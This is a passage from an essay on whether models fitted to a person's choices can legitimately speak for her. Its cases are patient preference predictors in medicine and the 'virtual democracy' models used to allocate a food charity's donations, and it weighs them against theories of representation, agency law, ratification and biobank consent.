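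Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version called the P4 that would learn from the individual instead. They would fine-tune a large language model (train it further) on text by or about one person, which could include emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. The P4 would predict which treatment she wants, how she would like others to make the decision (for instance, how much say her family should have), and how certain she is about both.

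One source they suggest is choices between invented options that trade one value against another, the same kind of data the food charity used to train its models. The P4's current developers have moved further toward this approach. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a system that learns a person's priorities through structured scenarios. So the medical and allocation models may end up technically very similar, and any difference in their authority would have to come from how people use them.

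Earp and colleagues would ideally get permission to use the predictor from the patient while she can still give it, or else from the surrogate. For cases where nobody gave permission in advance, they list several options, from asking the next of kin to going ahead without permission, and decline to choose between them. But they say that relatives with legal authority should decide what role the predictor plays. So even the predictor's inventors don't treat its output as a decision by the patient.

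### Is a correct guess enough to respect someone?

Some philosophers think a prediction from group data would fail to respect a patient even if it were right. Earp and colleagues name Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John as the main critics.

Sharadin compares the predictor to a puzzle about evidence in court. A blue bus runs a man over, and one company owns 99% of the blue buses in town. Many legal scholars think a court should not hold the company liable on that figure alone, because it reflects the size of the fleet and ignores any steps the company took to drive more safely than others. Inferring a woman's wishes from her age, race and marital status seems to make a similar mistake. It treats her preferences as fixed by the groups she belongs to, when she can form and revise them for reasons.

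John worries that the prediction may not rest on reasons the patient would endorse. He imagines Jane, an elderly woman and lifelong observant Catholic. Her age and religion may both help predict what she would want, but she might regard only her religion as a reason for choosing a treatment. If her age changes the prediction, doctors who follow it act on a consideration she would have thought irrelevant.

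Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler wrote the fullest defence of the predictor. They answer John by distinguishing evidence from reasons. The predictor uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for the treatment. They also point out that an unconscious patient can't make her own decisions, so no method of prediction takes that ability away from her. Others can still make the rest of her life go as she would have wanted. That depends on which treatment she gets, not on the surrogate's reasoning, which isn't part of her life.

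They accept that this leaves an awkward case, in which a patient did not want anyone to consider her place of birth but including it would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55% to 75%. They would usually include it, though they agree that her wish has some weight. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, finds their defence convincing against the earlier objections but adds his own, based on people's preferences about how others predict their preferences. Earp and colleagues respond that people should be free to decline the P4 or to rule out certain sources, such as old social media posts.

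The defence is strong for medicine because it relies on the facts that the patient can't decide for herself and that she is the one who will be treated. Benzinger and colleagues make a related point in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, using a distinction close to Enoch's. Neither an algorithm nor a human surrogate advances a patient's sovereignty, but both can help her get treatment that fits her values.

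A personalised predictor would avoid much of Sharadin's objection because it would use the patient's own words. But *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if the patient left relevant evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors can presumably read it themselves. If she left only unrelated emails and posts, it is unclear why training on them would reveal her views on ventilators. This conclusion is probably premature, because a program might find a pattern in thousands of small clues that no relative would have time to piece together. Experiments would be needed to show whether it can.

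### What the recent tests measured

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first proof of concept with machine learning, which used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with a best accuracy of 70.6%. Two of the researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier published doubts about the P4.

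Language models have so far done about as well. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, by then an old model, reached roughly 70% accuracy. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off. A follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, cautions that the earlier results don't show that such models can tell one person from another, because the people in the data had very similar preferences.

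In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 workshop participants in Singapore to train an AI agent as their personal proxy for care planning, and found 86.7% agreement with it. The group was tiny, but the participants could say whether the agent was right, a check no hospital would have.

None of these studies predicted the wishes of patients who had lost the ability to decide. According to a news article, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, a researcher named Ahmad has been working towards tests with patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that even this isn't conclusive, because a serious illness may change what a person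 wants. They had not yet finished and formally tested a P4 of their own.

In the same article, Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it because of a fear of needles like that of Enoch's second patient. This policy is humane, but it means the right answer sometimes differs from what the patient would have said. Someone has to decide which of her preferences are deep and which are lapses. An unconscious patient can't make that decision for herself, as R2 did at the food charity when he chose his written rules over the model that matched more of his answers.

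### How far the comparison holds

The complaint about group data mostly doesn't apply to the charity, because its designers fitted each model to one person's own answers. A volunteer's model does not assume that she thinks like other volunteers, so in this respect it is better grounded than a population-based predictor. The complaint does apply to Chandak and colleagues' country models, and to any digital twin that falls back on what people in general think. John's objection also still partly applies, since a model that reproduces someone's choices may not rely on her reasons.

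The comparison with medicine is weakest on the reason for predicting. Doctors predict a patient's preferences because she can't state them. If she wakes up, they have to ask her, and a hospital that kept following the algorithm because it was 95% accurate would violate her rights. The charity's participants can answer an email, and the number of donations doesn't make them unable to decide or to appoint someone to decide for them.

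The same difference lets the charity check its models in a way that hospitals can't. It can show a participant last week's rankings, ask which ones she disagrees with, and retrain her model or remove it. She can also tell the charity if she changes her mind. These checks would make the charity's models easier to trust than any medical predictor. But they require the judgment of the person the model was supposed to replace, and the more the charity relies on her corrections to justify acting for her, the less it relies on the prediction.

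An even larger difference is whose life the decision affects. We care about what an unconscious woman would have chosen because it is her body and her death. Derek Parfit describes meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed. If a friend of his then helped her, that would be kind, but Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler observe that it would not be a way of respecting Parfit's autonomy. A volunteer's view that the shelter should get the bread is a preference of this kind. It may be wise and sincere, but if the pantry gets the bread instead, her own life doesn't go against her values the way a patient's does when she is given treatment she would have refused.

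The technique used to predict a preference doesn't determine whether doctors have a reason to act on it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that a small neural network, fitted to 20 of a respondent's choices between patients, predicted that respondent's other choices with 82% accuracy. A hospital could use similar data to predict whether the respondent would accept dialysis herself. If she were in a coma, that prediction would give her doctors a reason to treat her or to stop. A prediction of which stranger she would give a kidney to would give them no comparable reason to put that stranger first. It also matters that a mistake would harm her in the first case and one of the strangers in the second.

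There are exceptions at the charity, because each participant has some interests of her own in how it runs. A volunteer's driving time is part of her life, so if a dispatcher couldn't reach her, following a program's prediction of which trips she would be willing to make would be a way of respecting her. A pantry director also has a say over which food his pantry accepts. But the models rank recipients for everyone, and even the director's model mostly ranks organisations other than his own.

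As next of kin, a son can decide for a mother who never appointed him, because a legislature gave relatives that power for situations in which someone has to decide and the patient can't. He also has to answer to doctors and, if necessary, a court. His case shows that one person may decide for another without her authorisation, but it doesn't give the defender a better precedent, because no law gives a fitted model a similar position. If the charity's board adopted a rule that gave it one, the authority would come from the board or from whoever had empowered it. The participants' answers would only shape how the system used that authority.

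An appointed proxy is a more promising comparison for the inheritance claim, because the patient's act gives the proxy power over cases that neither of them foresaw. A participant who examined a model and told the charity to let it vote for her would be doing something similar. Her authorisation would count even if the model were only moderately accurate, just as a wife's does when she appoints a husband who often misjudges her wishes. But a patient can appoint someone to decide only about her own treatment, not her neighbour's, and a participant can likewise hand over only whatever share in the decision she already has. The eight people who left the charity's study before choosing between two models are harder to compare with patients who appointed a proxy, and no law supplies a default for them.

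Patients seem to want predictions mainly as advice. In a survey that Wendler and colleagues published in 2016, 54% wanted their families to receive the predictor's output, and 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected. Only 7% wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objection. Surrogates feel the same way. Of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Medicine therefore offers more support for Lee and colleagues' tool, which leaves the choice to a dispatcher, than for the automatic decisions that Kahng and colleagues had in mind.

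## Can a fitted model be someone's representative?

A husband who decides for his unconscious wife may guess her wishes wrong, but doctors can argue with him, tell him about a new treatment and ask him to explain his decision. We usually expect to be able to do the same with anyone who represents us. The designers of virtual democracy call their models proxies and describe them as voting on people's behalf, which suggests that a formula can be a representative too.

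### Resembling someone and acting for someone

Political theorists use the word "representation" in several senses, which Hanna Pitkin sorted out in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In one sense, a representative is someone who has received the right to act for others, for example by winning an election. In another, she is someone who has to answer to them for what she does. Representation can also mean resemblance, as when people say that a parliament represents a country because its members are like the population. And it can mean the work of acting for people, in their interests and with attention to their wishes. (Pitkin also discusses symbols, such as flags, which represent people as long as people accept them.)

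Someone often represents a group in one of these senses but not in another. Nurses can elect a union official who has never worked on a ward, and a nurse whom nobody elected may share all their opinions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, most of these senses also have their own standard for judging representatives, so people who disagree about whether someone is a good representative may be applying different standards.

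A fitted model represents a person best in the sense of resembling her, since designers build it to match her answers. But a thing can resemble a person without acting for her, just as even a perfect portrait of an ambassador can't negotiate a treaty. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) explains the difference. Acting for someone involves two terms, such as a lawyer and a client. A portrait involves a third, because it shows its sitter *as* something, such as a general as a hero. The food charity's model shows a volunteer as someone who adds up eight weighted factors. That may be accurate, but the modeller chose to portray her that way.

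Accountability is harder still for a model to provide. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points out that the word can mean either that people punish a representative, usually by voting her out, or that she explains to them what she did and why. A politician listens to voters partly because she might lose her seat. The charity could delete a participant's model if he complained about it, but the prospect of deletion can't make a formula more careful. The formula also can't ask him whether he still agrees with it. Participants did discuss their models' mistakes in the study's third session, but with a researcher.

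In Pitkin's account, acting for people means promoting their interests while treating them as able to act and judge for themselves. A representative doesn't need instructions for every decision, but the people's wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". A volunteer's present wishes can hardly be relevant to votes she never hears about. The charity would come closer to meeting this condition if it told her how her model had voted and let her object, although on a busy day she could follow only a few votes.

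### Delegates, trustees and a case without instructions

Theorists have long disagreed about how closely a representative should follow people's wishes. The delegate view, associated with James Madison, is that she should do what they want, and the trustee view is that she should do what she thinks best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee view in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, telling them that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin thought both sides were right, because the representative must really act and the people must in some sense act through her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI systems that may decide or advise on our behalf.

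The charity's models look like delegates, since each is supposed to rank recipients as its participant would. But when a case isn't covered by instructions, a human delegate can ask the person she represents, and a trustee can use her own judgment. In the case of the pantry that had closed for repairs, a delegate would ask the volunteer whether the gap in its donations should count, and a trustee would see that nobody had overlooked the pantry. The model can do neither, so it gives the gap its usual weight.

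Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, argues that the old dispute treats three questions as one: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how much she responds to the threat of punishment. She can be like a trustee in one respect and like a delegate in another. The charity's models combine a delegate's reliance on other people's judgment with a trustee's freedom from pressure. This mixture is awkward because Burke wanted voters to leave a representative alone so that she could think. In the same speech, he objected to instructions that settle a question before anyone has debated it, as a fitted model always does.

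### Evidence of someone's views and control over a representative

The philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between indicative and responsive representation suits statistical models better. In indicative representation, the representative's views are evidence of what the people think. A randomly selected jury is representative in this way because its members' views are likely to be typical. In responsive representation, the people's views shape what the representative does. An ambassador who takes orders from her government is responsive even if she privately disagrees with every order.

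A fitted model is indicative to the extent that it predicts well. It is also responsive during training, because each answer a participant gives can change the weights. After the designers freeze the model, its votes no longer change when a participant changes her mind.

They could let her answer more questions and retrain the model, but this would give her only limited control. Suppose that last month she judged ten pairs of recipients that differed only in size, by about the same amount each time, and always chose the larger one. She has since decided that smaller organisations should come first, and she picks the smaller one in five new pairs like these. A model fitted to all fifteen answers will still favour the larger recipient, with a predicted probability of about two thirds, because the fitting program averages her new answers with her old ones. An ambassador who receives a new instruction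 from the government stops following the old one. To steer the model properly, the participant would need to be able to withdraw earlier answers or change a weight by hand, as people could with the rules they wrote themselves.

Some human representatives don't take instructions either. Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) describes "gyroscopic representation", in which voters choose a politician for her convictions and then leave her to follow them. A frozen model is similarly constant, since its weights don't change. Gyroscopic politicians don't meet the standard of accountability for politicians who promise to carry out voters' wishes, but Mansbridge thinks they can still be legitimate representatives and proposes other criteria for judging them.

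On this view, choosing a representative carefully at the start can replace much of the later monitoring and punishment. Eight people left early without choosing a model. The 15 participants who chose between two models had better evidence than most voters get, because they had seen where each model disagreed with them. Their choice was narrow, since both models used the same eight factors, but many elections also offer only two serious candidates.

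The larger difficulty is that the 15 participants, by choosing a model, committed themselves to a rule rather than finding someone who shares their concerns and will act on them. Mansbridge's model of selection works only when a representative already has her own reasons for doing what the voter wants. Someone who votes for a politician because the politician cares about the poor expects her to recognise poverty in forms that never came up in the campaign. A participant who wants to help the poor and picks a model that weights poverty heavily gets a heavy weight on a neighbourhood's poverty rate. If a shelter for homeless people opens in a rich district, the politician can find out who sleeps there, but the model may score the shelter on the district's figures.

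### Acceptance by an audience

A defender could turn to a less demanding general account that Rehfeld has also proposed, on which someone is a representative if a relevant audience accepts her as one. It explains cases that are difficult for theories based on elections. For example, a dictatorship's ambassador can represent its people at the United Nations because the other members let her take the seat, even if the people had no say. Rehfeld writes about accepting a person, but we could stretch his account to cover a formula. The 23 models would then represent the participants if the charity's dispatchers accepted the rankings as the participants' votes.

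The theory is too broad to give the inheritance claim much support. If it applies to the dictator's ambassador, it can't show that the people she represents have reason to accept what she decides. Wendy Salkin makes a similar distinction in her work on informal representatives, such as a person whom journalists treat as the voice of a community. An audience can give such a person influence by treating her statements as the group's, even if she doesn't know about it or want the role. Salkin insists that this isn't authorisation, which someone has to grant consciously.

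Acceptance by a much larger audience wouldn't make a fitted model everyone's representative. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support exceeded 75% in China but was 31% in Britain. These figures measure support for the idea, but they don't make any particular system the representative of the people who said no.

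### Handing a vote to another person

Proxy voting offers the defender a closer comparison, because the voter picks her own representative. In *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, Green-Armytage (2014) proposes a system in which citizens can vote directly on any issue or delegate their vote to a proxy they choose. They can use different proxies for different issues and take the vote back when they like. A voter might choose someone she knows well, an expert on the subject, or someone whose past votes resemble her own.

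Green-Armytage uses a simple model to show why she might do better with a proxy. It assumes that a voter has underlying values but may not know enough about an issue to vote in line with them. It then measures how far a vote lands from the position that would express her values perfectly, and squares the distance. She should delegate if she expects the proxy's vote to land closer than her own:

$$E\big[(d + e_p)^2\big] < E\big[e_v^2\big]$$

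Here $e_v$ is the voter's error, $e_p$ is the proxy's error in expressing the proxy's values, and $d$ is the difference between their values. Suppose the voter's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 3, so her expected loss is 9. A better-informed proxy has values that differ from hers by 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. Delegating lowers her expected loss to 1 + 4 = 5, so she should delegate even though they don't fully agree.

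A model fitted to her own answers might beat the proxy by the same measure if her errors are random, because the fitting averages most of them out. But if she makes the same mistake every time because she doesn't know something, the model learns the mistake. Green-Armytage describes delegation as transferring power from the voter to the proxy and information from the proxy to the voter. A volunteer who doesn't know which pantries have working fridges can give her vote to a dispatcher who does, whereas a model fitted to her answers can give the charity only the information in those answers.

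Green-Armytage's practical scheme also involves the voter more in the decision than the word "proxy" suggests. People willing to serve as models for others publish their votes, perhaps with their reasons. A voter who is unsure can copy one of these votes onto her own ballot. She can also copy all of a proxy's votes with a single command, in which case she may give the new question no more thought than the charity's participants would, but someone she trusts has still looked at it.

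In 1970 Martin Shubik, an early critic of computerised direct voting, worried that if people could vote instantly, those who read and think about politics would have no time to influence everyone else. He suggested holding every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart. A virtual vote takes seconds, but delaying it wouldn't help, because argument can't change frozen models. A food charity can't wait six weeks to allocate a load of bread, but it could leave time for argument before it adopts or retrains the models.

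### Software that votes for its owner

Some researchers want software proxies that keep learning. In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) imagines a citizen named Sylvia whose "voting avatar" votes for her on a daily list of public issues, which she mostly ignores. The avatar has learned from her emails, her conversations and a number of votes she still casts herself every month. She corrects its mistakes by talking to it. Once it suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars, because she had looked at some dubious websites out of curiosity. A five-minute discussion fixed this and helped her work out what she thought.

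Sylvia's avatar avoids several of the frozen model's failings. It searches for new information, summarizes the reasons for each suggestion, and warns her when a vote conflicts with her earlier positions. She can also overrule it. It therefore comes much closer to responsive representation, at least when she pays attention. In the Mars episode, the avatar mistook her curiosity for an opinion, and she happened to notice. On a day when she wasn't paying attention, such a mistake could go uncorrected. Grandi presents the story as fiction and suggests starting with tools that help people form and express their own views.

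One argument for giving citizens software agents that act for them in politics is that direct democracy asks too much of people. When Madrid let its citizens vote online on the renovation of a major square, only 8% of those eligible took part. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal agent and using these agents to reduce or replace the role of politicians. As Lechterman describes the plan, citizens would train their agents by answering surveys and sharing data, and the agents would negotiate with one another to write and approve laws. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) revives the idea with language models. Each agent would reflect its owner's political views, ethical intuitions and preferences about how to allocate resources, and would vote on every legislative proposal.

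A voter who supports a party's tax policy but dislikes its housing policy has to accept or reject both, and everyone in her district usually gets the same member of parliament. A personal agent could instead follow her views on each policy. An AI Frontiers article on political proxies suggests that ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, with more choices than yes or no. The agent would vote without consulting her if her past behaviour made her position clear, and otherwise ask her. It could also test itself by guessing her answer to a new question and checking the guess with her, and each person could decide how often it asked.

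If a new recipient were larger than any in the training data, a food charity's software could easily put the case to a few participants before using their models. But the software would first have to detect that the case was new. That is easy when a number is unusually large, but harder when a pantry has reopened and its numbers are ordinary. In a case like that, the software may use a model that is confident but wrong, without consulting the participants.

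Lechterman's main objection to Hidalgo's plan is that politicians do more than pass on preferences. Good ones negotiate, find experts, and exercise judgment on questions that most citizens have no time to study. Politicians also have to compete for the approval of all their constituents. Automated direct democracy might favour people with the education, time and motivation to use it well. The charity's study gives some reason to take this concern seriously, because participants whose jobs or schedules changed never got to compare their models.

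He also objects that the plan neglects deliberation. Many theorists of democracy think that people come to know what they want partly by exchanging reasons with others, so a program that collects their existing preferences may collect prejudices and mistakes that a discussion would have corrected. AI Frontiers concedes a similar problem with its own proposal. If people let their proxies argue and only hear the result, they may lose the habit of forming political views, or start to believe the software's version of what they think.

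*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) grants that ordinary representatives don't always do what voters want either, but it also doubts that a group would learn as much from a simulated debate between software agents. Political opponents have a motive to find facts that the other side would prefer to ignore, and a simulated debate might not bring those facts out. At a meeting about the charity's bread, the manager of the reopened pantry could say that nobody was there to receive food in the spring, but in a virtual vote she could do so only if the designers gave her a way to.

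Some researchers avoid these problems by defining representation more narrowly. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat it as simulating a person's behaviour so that the decision procedure produces an equivalent outcome. At Google DeepMind, they trained language models to stand in for people in a consensus-finding exercise and concluded that the approach is feasible. This definition is useful because engineers can test whether a system meets it, but it also means that resembling a person is enough to represent them. If a stranger took a volunteer's seat at a meeting and voted just as she would have, he would count as her representative even though she never sent him.

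### Can people consent to an inference they can't follow?

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that systems like these should not make binding decisions. They examine tools that take people's opinions, often in their own words, and use AI to work out what the group thinks. Some of these tools predict how much each participant would like each of several draft statements. The predictions fill a table called a will matrix, with a row per person and a column per statement, and a voting rule then picks the winning statement. This is close to virtual democracy, except that language models make the predictions instead of weighted sums.

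Revel and Pénigaud base their objection on the idea that political legitimacy depends on informed consent. The rules by which people gain power over others must therefore be clear to everyone, and everyone must know this. In an ordinary election, a citizen marks her own ballot and knows that it counts once. When a language model converts her words into numbers, she can't see how it does so or check that it treats her neighbour's words the same way. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that her consent may not be informed, since "one cannot commit to something one does not understand".

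As a remedy, Revel and Pénigaud consider asking the language model to justify a result by tracing it back to the reasons and concerns that individual participants expressed. But a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any result, whether or not that justification describes how the system reached it. They therefore call this form of accountability "highly precarious". They accept that a will matrix would make the process easier to explain, though the predictions that fill it may be hard to interpret.

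The food charity's linear models make genuine tracing possible. In the earlier example of a volunteer with invented weights, the shelter outscored the pantry by 0.40. That lead has three parts:

$$0.40 = \underbrace{(-2 \times 0.4)}_{\text{longer drive}} + \underbrace{(1.5 \times 0.6)}_{\text{more poverty}} + \underbrace{(1 \times 0.3)}_{\text{longer wait}}$$

The shelter loses 0.8 points for the longer drive and gains 0.9 for its greater poverty and 0.3 for its longer wait. Anyone with a calculator can check these numbers and add up the Borda points. These calculations are what produced the result, unlike the justification a language model gives for its answer. The designers can also refit the model without one of the volunteer's answers to see how much that answer mattered.

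The complaint that nobody can understand how answers become decisions therefore does not apply to a linear model. Whether the participants gave informed consent still depends on what someone showed them, and the eight who left early never saw graphs of their models. Some explanations also depend on the designers' choices. For example, every part of the breakdown is zero for the animal shelter and the matching soup kitchen, and the only explanation for the tie is that the designers left out the type of organisation.

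Revel and Pénigaud have another objection, which transparency doesn't meet. They argue that an official who misapplies a principle can be held responsible because the principle is supposed to mean something to her, and that a language model can't be answerable in this way. A weighted sum can't be either, because although it can show that poverty contributed 0.9 points, a person has to reply if the pantry's manager asks why poverty should count for so much. The volunteer could defend her weights if she knew that her model had voted. The charity could defend its decision to use the models, but it would then be speaking for itself and not for the volunteer.

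They also warn against overstating how well a system matches people's wishes. On their view, a group has no single will to discover. In their example with seven voters, one option has a clear majority of first choices but another wins the Borda count, so even complete knowledge of everyone's rankings doesn't settle what the group wants. If a system is presented as the people's will anyway, it can be used to silence its critics, since it seems to represent them too. Most people accept that an elected politician may disagree with her voters, which leaves them room to protest. But if a pantry director complains that his clients went without bread, and the charity replies that his own model ranked the shelter first, he will have to explain why he disagrees with a model of his own judgments.

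## What did the participants authorise?

A pantry director whose own model voted against his pantry could object that he never gave it permission to vote. If he did give permission, the charity can fairly reply that people often have to accept unforeseen results from a procedure they agreed to. This version of the inheritance claim is the hardest to dismiss, because it requires only that the participants gave the system the right to decide in their name beforehand, whether or not the model predicts them accurately.

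### Authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of authorisation in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). When one person acts for another, Hobbes calls the first the actor and the second, who owns the action, the author. Authority is the right to do something, and the actor gets it by commission from the person whose right it is. An agreement the actor makes with that authority binds the author as fully as if he had made it himself.

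Hobbes also says that the actor binds the author as far as the commission goes, "but no farther". People who authorise a representative "without stint" own everything he does in their name, but if they restrict him, they own only what falls within the restrictions. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so, Hobbes adds, at his own risk. A pantry that loses a donation could therefore fairly ask the charity to show what each participant had authorised.

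Hobbes needed the unlimited version of authorisation for his politics. Later in *Leviathan*, he argues that subjects can't accuse their sovereign of wronging them, because they have authorised everything he does. On his argument, a broad authorisation leaves a person with fewer grounds for complaint, which is a good reason not to read one into an act that doesn't clearly express it.

### The rules of agency

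Agency law determines when one person (the agent) can act for another (the principal) with legal effect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a standard American reference, sets out rules that courts have developed. Under its definition, an agent must consent to act for the principal and remain under her control. A formula can't consent, so a participant's model isn't her agent. It makes more sense to treat the charity as the agent and the model as a standing instruction on how to cast her vote. The rules are useful here, even though a court might never treat a food ranking as a legal transaction, because lawyers have had to settle precisely who authorised what.

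An agent's authority begins when the principal says or does something that the agent can reasonably understand as permission. According to Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority covers whatever is necessary or incidental to that. A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the client's behalf. An agent sent to buy rare books for a collector may sign the purchase contract, but not if the seller has added a clause that limits the collector's right to sue over something unrelated. In a 2018 case, the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had acted without authority when signing an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form.

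The agent must also keep considering what the principal wants, because under the American Law Institute's rules, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes each time it acts. Authority ends if circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If the charity runs the models without anyone looking at the results, nobody can notice a change like the pantry closing for repairs.

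Under these rules, as in a hospital, a prediction of what someone would want can guide or limit the authority to act for her, but it can't create that authority.

### Approval after the fact

According to the American Law Institute, when a principal ratifies an act that an agent performed without permission, the act has the same legal effect as if the principal had authorised it. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events.

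DeMott explains in *Ratification* that consent in advance can be much more general than consent afterwards. A principal can authorise an agent to make all her deals without hearing about any of them. To ratify a deal afterwards, she has to know the material facts and indicate which act she is approving. So a participant who says "Let it vote for me next year" may give a valid authorisation without knowing about the individual votes, but she ratifies nothing if she says "I approve of everything my model did last year" without having looked at any of it.

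In one of DeMott's cases, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court held that his conduct did not clearly amount to ratification, and the papers he had signed did not include a statement that accepting the money would ratify the settlement. Likewise, a participant who keeps driving for the charity, or whose pantry keeps accepting its food, has not thereby approved of her model's votes. Silence can count as approval, for instance when past dealings give others good reason to take it that way, but the silent person has to know what happened.

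Ratification would also be a poor sole basis for the system's authority. DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether a deal turns out well before she commits. A pantry director could likewise approve the weeks when his pantry received bread and disown the others. Prior authorisation avoids this problem because the director gives it before he knows which pantries will receive bread.

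### Why people can own results they did not foresee

Suppose an investor tells her broker to sell her shares if the price falls below $50. The market unexpectedly collapses overnight, and the broker sells at $38. She didn't foresee this and may regret it, but she authorised the sale because she gave the order knowing that the broker wouldn't ask her again. Contracts and laws work in a similar way. An insurance policy can cover a kind of storm that neither party had imagined, and a tax on company profits applies to companies in industries that didn't exist when the legislature passed it. Such orders, contracts and laws would be of little use if people could authorise only what they foresaw.

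This argument can also settle a question that the participants' answers leave open. In the earlier example, a participant's answers couldn't show whether credit for size should keep growing, as in model A, or stop at 500 clients, as in model B. But if she saw both models and told the charity to use A, that instruction would make A's vote for the larger recipient hers.

A critic can reply that most instructions come with someone to interpret them. Judges read a statute or contract in light of its purpose when a strange case arises, and agents have to read their instructions sensibly. A model has no interpreter unless the charity provides one. The investor's order shows that people can choose to do without one. R2, the shelter and pantry director who preferred his written rules, may have wanted that, since according to Lee and colleagues he meant to build a rule and then follow whatever it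 recommended. A participant who assumed that a dispatcher would catch the strange cases has authorised less than R2 has, even if their models are identical.

### What a valid authorisation needs

Whether a participant authorised the system therefore depends on what she did and what she understood. First, she has to do something she means as authorisation. If she only tells a friend which pantry she would choose, she hasn't asked the friend to send the food there.

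A participant also needs to know which decisions her permission covers, where and for how long. At the time of the study, 412 Food Rescue was extending its model to organisations in four other cities, including San Francisco. If a volunteer let her model vote on donations in Pittsburgh, that permission would not have covered donations in California.

She also needs to know about the agent's other loyalties. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent with a conflict of interest needs the principal's consent and must disclose the facts that would affect her judgment. She can consent to a particular act or to a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of things. The charity would be acting for 23 people with different priorities, while its own staff held 46% of the vote. A donor would surely want to know that figure. The researchers took the weights from the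 opinions of people who attended a workshop or the final session. Three of the six donors attended neither, so they had no say when the others gave donors only 11% of the vote.

Finally, she has to be able to withdraw. A principal can normally revoke an agent's authority even if she promised not to, with narrow exceptions such as certain irrevocable proxies for voting shares. The revocation takes effect when the agent learns of it.

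### How far consent to a category can reach

Medical researchers have faced a similar question about scope. A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for later studies, most of them not yet designed when donors give their samples. Asking every donor about every study would be slow and expensive, so many biobanks ask for broad consent, which covers a type of research instead of a particular project. UK Biobank recruited about half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and asked them to agree to health-related research in general. Scientists have since sequenced nearly all of the donors' genomes, which would have been far too expensive when recruitment began. This is plainly health research, so it would be odd to say that the donors hadn't agreed to it, even though few can have pictured it.

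Hansson and colleagues argued in *Should Donors Be Allowed to Give Broad Consent to Future Biobank Research?* (2006) that broad consent is acceptable if researchers handle personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves each new study. Critics object that nobody can be informed about a study that doesn't exist yet, and that a right to withdraw means little to donors who never hear what researchers are doing with their samples. American federal rules, revised in 2017, address the first objection partly by requiring researchers who ask for broad consent to describe the types of study they may carry out. Unless the researchers plan to tell donors about each study, they must also warn donors that they might have refused some of the studies.

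Donors must understand even a broad category of research to authorise it. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what many of them believed was research on diabetes. The consent form referred more vaguely to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to return the samples and pay $700,000 to settle the dispute.

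The biobank debate suggests that people can consent to unforeseen cases if they understand the category and someone checks that each new case belongs to it. For the charity, "surplus food in Pittsburgh" could be such a category, and it would include a pantry larger than any the participants had considered. But biobank donors only let researchers use something of theirs, and nobody attributes the findings to them. A virtual vote's designers claim more, because they say the system votes on the participants' behalf. A participant who lets researchers use her answers as data has given only the kind of permission a biobank donor gives.

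### A ladder of acts

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, describe meaningful participation as a ladder in which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have agency, the power to shape the outcome. They studied people with indirect ties to AI systems by interviewing 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, but their point that each step depends on the earlier ones also applies to authorisation. The table lists what a participant in a virtual democracy might do, starting with the act that gives the least permission.

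| Act | What it authorises | Who did it at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a survey question | Use of the answer for the purpose she knew about | All participants |
| Continuing after learning that her answers will train a system | Use of her answers as training data | Very probably all |
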